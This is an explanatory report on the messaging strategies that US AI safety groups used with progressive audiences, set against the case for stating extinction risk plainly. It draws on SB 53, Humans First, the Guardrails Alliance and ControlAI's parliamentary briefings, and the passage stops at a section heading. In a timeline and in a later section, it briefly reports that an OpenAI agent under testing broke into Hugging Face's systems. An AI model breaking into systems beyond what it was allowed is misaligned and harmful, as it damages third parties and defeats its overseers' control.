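# Messaging strategies AI safety groups used to reach progressive audiences

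## AI safety groups, progressives and the distance between them

AI safety groups are organisations whose founding or main concern is severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. In the United States, most of them work to pass laws, and since 2023 they have looked for allies among progressives, including Democratic legislators, unions, consumer and civil rights groups, and left-wing activists. Many progressives already objected to the AI industry over discrimination, lost work and the power of a few companies, and many distrusted the safety groups. So the groups often presented their proposals as a check on Big Tech, protection for whistleblowers and workers, or a response to harm AI is already doing, and said less about human extinction. Some of their own supporters thought this was a mistake, and some critics thought it was deceptive.

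### What the groups fear and what they ask for

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass deaths or damage on a comparable scale, whether because someone uses it to make a biological weapon or because people lose control of the system. Extinction risk is the most extreme case, the chance that AI kills everyone. Bills mostly address catastrophic risk, and they set a low threshold for it. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable general AI models of their time), sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the routes that count: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits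 without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. An airliner crash can exceed the 50-person threshold, so a legislator can vote for such a law without holding any view on extinction.

The law, like most of what the groups ask for, centres on a published safety plan. A large developer must write down how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it will do if the model has them, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it handles the risks of models it runs in-house. It must publish the plan on its website and follow it. The state does not dictate the plan's contents, so the rule mainly holds a company to its own promises. Encode (2025), one of the groups behind the bill, noted in a letter of support that companies had already made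 such commitments voluntarily.

Large developers assess each new frontier model for catastrophic risk and publish a summary when they release the model. Many advocates also want independent auditors, which California left out of its law and Illinois later required, according to Qureshi's (2026) interview with Encode's founder. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Whistleblower protection covers employees who work on these risks if they warn the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or their own managers that the company is endangering the public or breaking the disclosure rules.

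A few groups want much more. Vael Gates founded Humans in Control, a grassroots organisation, in January 2026. It wants a verifiable international agreement against developing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental work) unless strong scientific evidence shows that people can control it. *Announcing Humans in Control* (2026) presents that goal alongside much more familiar concerns, such as employment, child safety, scams and surveillance.

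### The groups and the people they courted

Six organisations did most of the courting.

- Encode began in July 2020 as Encode Justice, a student campaign against biased algorithms in California's justice system. It now campaigns for frontier AI laws alongside bereaved mothers, family-first conservatives and Hollywood actors, as its founder, Sneha Revanur, told Qureshi.
- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It describes its purpose as keeping US leadership in AI and guarding against threats to national security.
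- Secure AI Project is a policy group that sponsored SB 53 together with Encode and Economic Security California Action. (In California a sponsor is an outside organisation that helps to write a bill and push it through.)
- The Future of Life Institute, which dates from 2014, works to steer powerful technologies away from "extreme large-scale risks", in the words of Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, a press release from the institute.
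- Americans for Responsible Innovation is a bipartisan group that former congressman Brad Carson and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded in late 2023. Its own account of itself, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, puts current harms, national security and emerging risks side by side.
- Humans First launched in March 2026 with a left wing and a right wing, after the Center for AI Safety had incubated it. It turned wholly conservative in April. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reported months later that the left wing was still setting itself up as a separate body and that its leader, Alexander McCoy, had gone.

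None of the six courted only progressives, and several had a different set of words ready for conservatives.

On the progressive side, Democratic legislators could pass laws, above all in California, where their party controls the legislature. Unions with an interest in AI included the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had worked on corporate power and discrimination for decades. The activists had varied backgrounds. About 75 people attended a Humans First meeting in a Manhattan church, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, including neighbours who wondered how data centres would affect electricity prices. Jeremy Ornstein, a Humans First strategist who opened the meeting, had organised for the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate campaign,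 until 2022.

### The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

Progressives who wanted expert advice on AI could already turn to "AI ethics", the usual name for research on bias, labour abuse and other harms from systems in use today. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety research to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked whether humans could control a machine much cleverer than themselves. They trace ethics research to critical theory and the social study of science. When a system does harm, safety researchers tend to suspect that its developers gave it the wrong objective, while ethics researchers tend to ask who built it, whose interests it serves, and which old inequality it has reproduced at scale.

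The quarrel became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known critique of language models. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute of her co-author Timnit Gebru, asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, complained that talk of long-term risk "distracts from the regulation and enforcement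 we need", a remark recorded in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*.

Philosophers call this the distraction argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes it as the claim that focusing on hypothetical catastrophes diverts attention and resources from real, immediate harms. A study by Hoes and Gilardi, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), provides some evidence against one version of the argument. People who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. The study does not show whether research money, expert time and legislative attention moved from current harms to existential risk, which was a large part of the ethics researchers' complaint.

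The depth of the split among researchers is harder to judge than either camp's rhetoric suggests. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same camp. But they counted anyone whose papers matched keywords from both fields as "mixed", which included about half of all authors with two or more papers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score 3,555 papers on how far each engaged with the other field. The model placed 95.4% under "disengagement" and only 32 papers under "radical confrontation". Ordinary specialisation would explain much of that disengagement, since a paper on fairness in lending has little reason to discuss superintelligence. The hostility appeared mostly in open letters, interviews and politics.

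The safety groups, though, needed help with politics. The AI Now Institute also lists the organisations behind a joint statement on AI, among them the Lawyers' Committee, the National Employment Law Project and the National Organization for Women. A safety group that approached this coalition was probably talking to people who had already heard the distraction argument from trusted colleagues.

### Effective altruism and technology money

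Donors from effective altruism (EA), a movement for doing the most good by evidence and calculation, funded much early AI safety work. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) traced the movement's roots to the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, to Bostrom, to early AI-risk research in Berkeley and to the newly rich of Silicon Valley. Those origins are unlikely to appeal to someone on the left who regards concentrated technology wealth as the problem.

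Some of the suspicion was about motive. POLITICO's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported a worry in Washington that EA's funders from the technology industry wanted to use safety rules to shield the leading AI companies from competition. That theory fits poorly with the fight over SB 1047, California's first frontier AI bill, which a wide swath of Big Tech opposed, according to Goldman (2024) in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. But safety groups did have financial ties to the industry. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of the Center for AI Safety's EA-linked grants, had also invested in the AI company Anthropic. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher, criticized his own side in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*: if people alarmed about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies,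 an onlooker might think that something was going wrong.

Some of the distance came from who belonged to the movement. POLITICO found suspicion of EA's mostly white and privileged membership, particularly among Black lawmakers who worried about how existing AI systems treat marginalised people. Transformer, which itself takes most of its funding from Moskovitz's grantmaker, described a field that had for years preferred closed-door meetings to public argument and seldom included people already affected by AI, such as women depicted in deepfake pornography or content moderators in Nairobi. A former Biden official said that "in DC, on the left they think EAs are the devil," while Silicon Valley places them just to the right of Elizabeth Warren.

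### One rule, four frames

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first, and it suggests what the problem is and who is to blame. Reframing means presenting the same policy under a different frame for a different audience. Take the duty to publish a safety plan. An advocate could defend it in any of these ways without altering a word of the law:

| Frame | What an advocate might say | The problem, and who is to blame |
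|---|---|---|
| Extinction prevention | "Companies are building machines that could kill us all. They should have to show how they will keep control." | Loss of control over AI; a reckless race among developers |
| Corporate accountability | "A few giant firms are gambling with public safety. Make them put their promises in writing and keep them." | Unchecked corporate power; executives and investors |
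| Worker protection | "Staff who see danger need a public promise to hold their employer to." | Silence inside companies; employers who punish dissent |
| Present harms | "These firms have already released products that hurt people. Stop taking their word on safety." | Careless releases; companies, and the politicians who let them |

The press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office announcing SB 1047, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, quoted supporters who praised the bill for different reasons. A retired Air Force general spoke about national security, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio about risks to democracies and public safety, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California about a market "dominated by a handful of corporate actors".

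The accountability frame fits the rule closely, because the duty requires a company to keep its commitments. The present-harms frame fits worst. A plan for incidents that kill dozens of people will do little for an applicant whom a hiring algorithm rejected unfairly, or for a teenager with a manipulative chatbot. Wiener told Goldman that other California bills dealt with discrimination and deepfakes and that "you can't do everything in one bill". An advocate who presents a safety plan mainly as a remedy for those harms promises something the policy does not deliver.

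Groups can close that gap by changing their policies, which is easy to mistake for changing their wording. The Future of Life Institute's declaration of March 2026 included demands for labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, and for criminal liability for executives in some cases of egregious harm. A parent or a union member might want these additional measures for their own sake. Groups can also change their allies. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, Public Citizen and Progressive Democrats of America supported the same declaration, as did conservative and religious organisations, and Hardin describes several in-person workshops where participants drafted it together.

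Judging what worked depends heavily on separating the effects of wording, policy and allies. Suppose a union endorses a bill after its sponsors have started talking about workers, added a whistleblower clause and brought in a labour organisation that the union trusts. The new wording may have helped persuade the union, or it may have had no effect. An experiment can hold the policy fixed and vary the message, but campaigns in Sacramento or Washington almost never do this.

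### From the extinction statement to the 2026 midterms

- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Leading AI scientists and the heads of the largest AI companies signed it.
- February 2024: Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.
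- Summer 2025: Senator Ted Cruz failed to attach a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI enforcement to federal budget legislation, as the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* recounts. Attempts at preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws, continued.
- September 2025: Newsom signed the narrower SB 53, which Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025) called a possible blueprint for the country.
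- March 2026: The Future of Life Institute and its partners issued their declaration, and Humans First launched. By the end of April Humans First was campaigning for an "America First AI policy", in the phrase that the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) took from its announcement.
- July 2026: An AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some experts had long thought that only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would move policymakers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Greg Casar, a progressive Democrat from Texas, demanded hearings in the Office of Rep. Casar's *Oversight Letter to OpenAI* (2026). Public Citizen, writing in Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, urged Congress to consider mandatory incident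 reports and independent safety evaluations, which safety groups had sought for years. Before the month was out, Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees of the leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown.
- November 2026: The country voted in midterm elections for which some Democrats had been running on AI safety platforms since at least the summer, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026).

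## The case for starting with corporate power, jobs and children

In the spring of 2026, Alex McCoy, who then led the left wing of Humans First, told Transformer that grievances about jobs and data centres, like those about surveillance and harm to children, were "symptoms" of the same problem, which was that a set of investors and executives who answer to nobody were trying to concentrate enormous power in their companies. On this view, the people who will release a model they cannot control are the same people who build a data centre over the neighbours' objections, so anyone who fights them over the data centre is already fighting the source of catastrophic risk.

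McCoy also argued that AI safety, however persuasive its case, will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins forces with constituencies that have power of their own. In his view, Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and whoever turns up organised will shape the result. He adopted the organisers' rule of centring the people most affected because, he said, they will fight hardest. He added that rich men in San Francisco talking about extinction do not bring hundreds of people to a protest. A march against the AI race in the city in March 2026 had drawn somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. But the Humans First meeting in Manhattan was small too, so his alternative had not yet drawn a large crowd either.

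He was right about the scale of the money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put the industry's donations to its super PACs and allied groups before the midterms at more than $180 million. (A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) But industry money was on both sides. The donors include Anthropic, and Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $40 million from Anthropic to a nonprofit that wants binding rules for frontier developers.

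The diagnosis is harder to judge. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* supports part of it, describing the local fights as a dispute over how much power a few technology firms should hold. Commercial rivalry also gives companies a reason to release models before they understand them. But a government laboratory under perfect democratic control could also lose control of a model if nobody there knew how to make it safe, and a terrorist would not have to be rich to get help from one. Curbing executives' power would change who decides to take the risk, and perhaps how fast, but it would not solve the technical problem of making models safe.

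John Sherman, a Baltimore video producer who came to the subject through a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, runs GuardRailNow, a nonprofit whose declared purpose is to prevent extinction by AI. He told Transformer that extinction was his main concern but that the movement had to take "side roads to get to the destination", because the direct route had left it stuck. He imagines a family in Ohio in which the father is uneasy about AI policies at work, a data centre is going up behind the school, nobody knows what the teenager is asking ChatGPT, and the daughter at college is thinking of dropping out to work in construction. Sherman wants to address all of these concerns, and would rather have regular people carry the message into their own communities than send in experts. He wants to make unsafe AI "bad for business". He is also willing to tell people directly that the companies are building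 something that experts think could kill everybody.

The problems McCoy calls symptoms share a cause with catastrophic risk, so addressing that cause helps with all of them. But starting with these problems leads people to catastrophic risk only if they stay involved. The father in Ohio might win a decent policy at work and then stop campaigning. The commentator Anton Leicht fears something similar in Congress, where popular measures could replace provisions on extinction risk in a bill. Anger is also hard to control. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to run its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language.

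### From a frightening message to a law

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) offers the most developed theory of how starting with familiar harms might help reduce catastrophic risk. The paper, led by the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, argues that messages about extinction run into psychological barriers, while familiar harms make AI matter more to voters. On this theory, those voters then demand rules, some of which will also reduce catastrophic risk.

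They describe three barriers:

- **Avoidance of death.** People who are reminded that they will die tend to cling to their existing view of the world and push the reminder away. Psychologists call the account of this behaviour terror management theory.
- **Poor intuition for exponential growth.** People underestimate how fast a doubling quantity grows, even when they know about the bias. A scenario in which AI speeds up its own improvement therefore feels unrealistic.
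- **No personal reference point.** People engage more with information that they can connect to their own lives. Almost nobody can do that with a machine takeover, except by way of the cinema.

Trippenbach and colleagues took all three barriers from research on other subjects, and they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that moved public opinion. They argue that its audience had a reference point because they knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That seems fair, but the first barrier still looks weak, since few films have reminded their viewers of death more forcefully. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment also counts against that barrier, because its readers grew more worried about catastrophe instead of pushing the warning away.

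There is better evidence that the worry led to little action. In various polls, about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, and that share held steady. But Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the international summit at Bletchley Park that followed. They rose in August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family say he had spent months talking to ChatGPT.

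That rise is part of the evidence for the second step. People judge how common a danger is by how easily they can recall a case, and a parent can easily imagine the Raines' loss. But search data jump with the news, as the paper concedes, and are weak evidence of lasting interest. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. Across the five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, although respondents ranked AI itself well below war, climate change and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one part of an economy that is making their lives less stable, and that campaigners should begin there. Their own message test fits that conclusion, since jobs and children did best and existential risk did worst.

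Messages about jobs may be less effective than they seem. People in the paper's focus groups cared a great deal about work, but they rarely connected the threat to political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain. If that is typical, a message about jobs needs an organisation that can turn individual worries into a shared demand, which is a good argument for McCoy's constituencies.

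Gage cites a November 2026 exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined AI with data centres, and the poll followed a summer of alarming AI incidents, so the result does not establish that campaigns about familiar harms made voters care.

The third step, from concern to demand for rules, is the most conventional. Officials and lobbyists settle an issue among themselves when voters ignore it, which in this case favours the industry, but legislators have a reason to act if several constituencies complain at once. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security came together as "the environment", though they warn that the comparison is a heuristic, not a prediction. Something similar was happening by September 2026, when LeftAction Team (2026), in *Tell Congress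 to Act NOW to Establish Guardrails for AI*, asked in a single sentence for protection of children, action on fraud and deepfakes, and safety testing.

Democrats needed little persuading to criticize Big Tech. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* described such attacks as second nature to most of the party, and compared the campaign against harmful chatbots to the fight with Big Tobacco in the 1990s. Some of the same messages also worked on the right. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* described Humans First, after its conservative turn, as fearful that AI could eliminate livelihoods.

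### Which rules would reach a dangerous frontier model?

The last step matters most, because an AI safety group gains little from a popular law that doesn't affect frontier models. Trippenbach and colleagues list several measures that a scandal over chatbots and suicide might produce and that would apply more broadly: testing before release, independent audits, liability, transparency and whistleblower protection. They contrast these with "shallow" measures such as age restrictions, parental controls and content warnings. The division is sensible but overrates the first group, because legislators could write almost any of those measures in a form that helps teenagers but does nothing about a model that can design a pathogen.

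| Rule | It would constrain a dangerous frontier model if... | It would not if... |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | testers look for help with weapons, cyberattacks and escape from control, and start before the company uses the model in-house | testers only check how a chatbot talks to minors, or start at public release |
| Independent audits | auditors can inspect the model, its training and the company's security | auditors only check age verification or bias in hiring |
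| Liability | the company expects to pay for large-scale harm and takes precautions | the damage is more than any company could pay |
| Whistleblower protection | it covers warnings about any serious danger, including from unreleased models | it covers only breaches of employment or consumer law |
| Age limits and parental controls | (hardly ever) | the danger has nothing to do with who is chatting, which is the usual case |
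| Limits on automated hiring, firing and monitoring | (hardly ever) | they bind employers and not developers, which is the usual case |
| Bans on new data centres | so many places refuse that developers run short of computing power | the developer builds somewhere else |

The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was still in testing, so a rule that took effect at public release would have come too late. But a campaign about a product that children already use gives legislators no particular reason to examine what the company is doing before release.

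The gap is widest on jobs. In a letter to Congress published by EPI, a labour-oriented think tank, the signatories ask for action on employers' use of AI, which they say threatens workers with discrimination, loss of privacy and economic insecurity. Those are good reasons for a law, but it would bind employers such as a warehouse that schedules shifts by algorithm, without limiting what a frontier developer could train. Whistleblower protection is the main exception, because the worker who needs it may be an engineer who has seen the danger.

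In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to the Senate in which it and many other organisations called for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits of advanced models. They described these as "a necessary foundation" and listed whistleblower protection and child chatbot rules separately, as other measures deserving attention. Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, which is best known for its advice to parents, also signed. Design It For Us, a youth group that had campaigned on social media, went further in its petition *Tell Congress*, asking for regulators to have the authority to block dangerous models.

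Groups that voters know from child safety and consumer protection did end up asking for frontier rules, as the theory predicts. But both appeals were based directly on the dangers of frontier AI. The Senate letter cited that summer's incidents and warned of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", while the petition led with automated AI research and loss of control. The incidents may have done more to bring these groups in than any message about children.

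### The Guardrails Alliance

The clearest example of McCoy's approach came from outside the safety groups. In June 2026, two progressive organisers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC. It had about $5 million from tech employees, unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). It opposed Leading the Future, an industry super PAC with more than $100 million. Thomas did not expect to match that sum, but she spoke of a "political home" for people who feared the industry was buying elections.

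Gage lists the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors among its backers, alongside people who work in AI. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 between them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was a major donor to Leading the Future. Guardrails later spent $1.2 million on general-election advertising, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). Its sister organisation threatened candidates who would not commit to safety rules with "active, mobilized opposition" (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

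Guardrails blames people more than technology. Guardrails Alliance's *Who we are*, a page from around the time of the launch, contrasts the public with "a handful of unaccountable billionaires" and says the group is not against technology. The group's *Who's behind it* profiles three of these billionaires, Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale, in the style of a police file, and a link on the page labels the section "Villains". Thomas also blamed the president. Blavity quotes her on stopping an "autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector", language that would put off most of the Republicans whom safety groups were also courting.

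Guardrails describes a "big tent" with room for trade unionists who fear for their jobs, parents who fear for their children, AI safety researchers, and progressives who have spent decades campaigning on corporate power and civil rights. It identifies a concern or cause for every group except the researchers, so a reader new to the field could not tell what they fear. The group's reasons for concern include accountability, democracy, workers, children and local communities. It promises to support candidates who will pass "meaningful AI safety rules" without explaining what would make a rule meaningful, and the page never mentions extinction or catastrophe.

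QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* campaign gives slightly more space to catastrophe. In it, more than 50 grassroots organisations ask politicians to pledge to reject Leading the Future. Surveillance and the replacement of workers come first, and mass death appears further down, as something for which the industry wants legal immunity. This is a neat way to raise catastrophe with an audience that cares about corporate power, because people can object to the immunity without believing in superintelligence.

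In its first contest, Guardrails put $250,000 behind Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Bores had written the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols, and his own advertisement featured Adam Raine's parents. A disclosure law would probably have done little for their son, but the advertisement linked his death to frontier rules through the candidate, since voters angry about chatbots would help elect someone who had already legislated on frontier models. This approach avoids having to turn a child-safety law into a frontier law, but it gives the politician little direction on frontier rules. Many voters moved by the advertisement would think he had kept his word even if he later traded away a frontier provision to win a chatbot rule.

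## The case for stating extinction risk plainly, and the case against a mass movement

Some people who fear catastrophe from AI think campaigning on jobs, children and corporate power is the wrong way to prevent it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks advocates who expect AI to kill everyone should say so. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about the politics of AI, takes catastrophic risk seriously but thinks safety groups should not try to build a popular movement.

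### Why a modest request can look suspicious

Soares made his case in mid-2025 in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a few months before he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues in part that people readily notice embarrassment, so an advocate who mentions extinction as though it were shameful teaches listeners to treat it that way. He would rather advocates describe it as an obvious and serious threat that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies also acknowledge. He isn't asking anyone to be brash and accepts that arrogance puts people off.

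Soares's main example is SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had friends among its drafters and urged them to be much more explicit about extinction and the need for enforceable rules. He says the bill more or less required companies to file annual safety reports. He argues that people who really believed everyone was going to die would ask for more, so the request looked "fishy" and politicians thought the bill was about something more ordinary. J.D. Vance, for instance, said that regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents".

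One of the drafters drew the opposite lesson, that the bill was slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have become law. Soares admits that the episode doesn't settle the question, because each of them interpreted it to fit what they already thought. Another weakness in his reading is that the two politicians he quotes, Vance and Ted Cruz, had no vote in Sacramento and were objecting to regulation in general. They would probably have objected more strongly to a stronger bill.

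Describing the problem in milder terms can also lead people to favor a weaker remedy. Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning they gave was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official answered that superintelligence might end up "wiping us completely off the map", and that this could start within three years. A less well-informed official might have concluded that the remedy was a better filter on what chatbots will explain.

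Soares's best evidence is the response to the book. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Even the SB 1047 drafter said the endorsements were challenging their sense of what Washington would tolerate, though they added that the frankness of 2025 might have failed in 2023. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not yet do so publicly, which matters a good deal to a group that needs their votes.

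Connor Leahy, who directs ControlAI's work in the United States, treats candour as a moral duty. In a joint post, he and Gabe accuse people of "lying for personal gain" if they want to stop the development of human-level AI but keep quiet about it to gain influence. The charge fits an advocate who privately wants a halt and publicly presents a reporting law as sufficient, but not someone who wants the law for its own sake or who mentions catastrophe second.

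A group can state the risk plainly and still choose which of its positions to present. PauseAI, an activist group that campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, trains its spokespeople with its *Core Messaging and Talking Points*, which covers only some of the group's positions. But every representative must be able to explain in plain language to any audience, "from a journalist to a neighbour", why current AI development is dangerous and what PauseAI wants done about it. Progressive and conservative audiences should therefore hear the same basic case.

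### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, a nonprofit based in Britain, put this approach into practice. Gabriel Alfour, who designed its strategy, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or extinction risk. Alfour thinks other organisations worry too much about respectability because they assume that persuasion is the hard part.

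Leticia García Martínez, who leads the group's work with UK parliamentarians, began with no inside contacts and relied heavily on cold emails and persistent follow-up. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she advises against opening a meeting with "AI poses an extinction risk", because the listener will ask how, and a campaigner has little authority to answer. She started instead with the 2023 extinction statement and handed over the list of signatories. Legislators sometimes remarked that even Bill Gates was on it. She could then explain that developers do not write an AI system's abilities line by line and cannot read them off afterwards, or compare AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies must show to be safe before the public uses them.

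García Martínez ended her briefings by asking lawmakers to sign a short public statement. Staffers and MPs who saw it in advance predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By mid-May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had briefed had signed. She judges the briefings by signatures because parliamentarians are polite and rarely tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time.

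The campaign grew faster once it had 40 or 50 supporters, who began to introduce their colleagues, and more than 100 had signed by the end of February 2026. García Martínez's later *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* covers the 140 introductory briefings she held from September 2024 to February 2026, 126 of them with parliamentarians and the rest with staff alone. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample and members of the House of Lords 35%, with most of the rest from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

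ControlAI's campaign had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, about 9% of all parliamentarians in those bodies, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post by lgonza and a co-author. The post reports that about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI went on to sign. There were a little over 160 meetings in all, which suggests that no more than about 80 people signed after a meeting and the rest signed without one. The two authors judge the campaign to be among the fastest of its kind in recent British politics, but they chose the eight campaigns they compared it with, and they disclose that they belong to a community that works with ControlAI.

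These figures disprove the prediction that nobody would sign. They cannot show that stating extinction risk plainly works better than a milder message, because nobody briefed a similar group of legislators about jobs or chatbots and then asked them to sign a comparable statement. The success rate also leaves out everyone who ignored the emails.

The statement is also more cautious than its reputation suggests. Its first sentence reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, which a sceptic could accept as fact. The signatory then agrees that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to keep its earlier promise to regulate the most powerful systems. ControlAI raised its real goal, a prohibition on superintelligence, more directly as the legislators came to understand the issue. It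 therefore warned of extinction but at first asked for a fairly ordinary remedy. Soares finds that combination suspicious, though the legislators do not seem to have minded it.

García Martínez credits events as well as candour, especially the spread of sexualised deepfakes, which led some parliamentarians to doubt existing law and want a deeper understanding. This gives some support to the argument for beginning with present harms.

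Two debates in the House of Lords followed. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. According to lgonza's post, ministers had at least 530 documented meetings with the AI industry or its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

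### Would the same approach work on Democrats?

There are several reasons for doubt. More than a third of García Martínez's sample sat in the House of Lords, whose members never face an election. British signatories were asking their government to honour its own commitment. American legislators, by contrast, faced a federal campaign to stop states from regulating AI at all and a super PAC ready to spend against them. Many Democrats also had allies in civil rights and labour organisations who saw talk of extinction as a distraction.

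She expected Labour and Conservative politicians to react very differently, but party mattered less than factors such as whether they had studied computer science or had a child who worked in technology. She advises advocates to tell everyone the same thing, because an advocate who changes the message to please a party will lose its trust when the party finds out. If American legislators are similar, advocates may not need a separate progressive message for Democrats.

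The American results are limited so far. ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. In about the first nine months, according to lgonza's post, it briefed 18 members and staff in more than 90 offices. Neither account gives the number of Americans who signed a statement. Senator Bernie Sanders, a prominent figure on the left, was willing to listen and met Soares and Yudkowsky in February 2026, but he had spent his career attacking large corporations and needed less persuading than most. Canada may be a better precedent than Britain for what a small staff can do. One employee met 100 lawmakers there in about nine months, and Miotti, in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, credits the group's work with a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence.

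ControlAI also wants the general public to hear the full warning. It pays online creators to make videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that all the videos on the group's own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration reached 1.6 million. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, spoke of a "massive awareness gap". The videos may well be closing it, but view counts don't show whether viewers changed their minds. Existential risk also did worst in the Seismic Foundation's message test.

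### Leicht's argument against a popular movement

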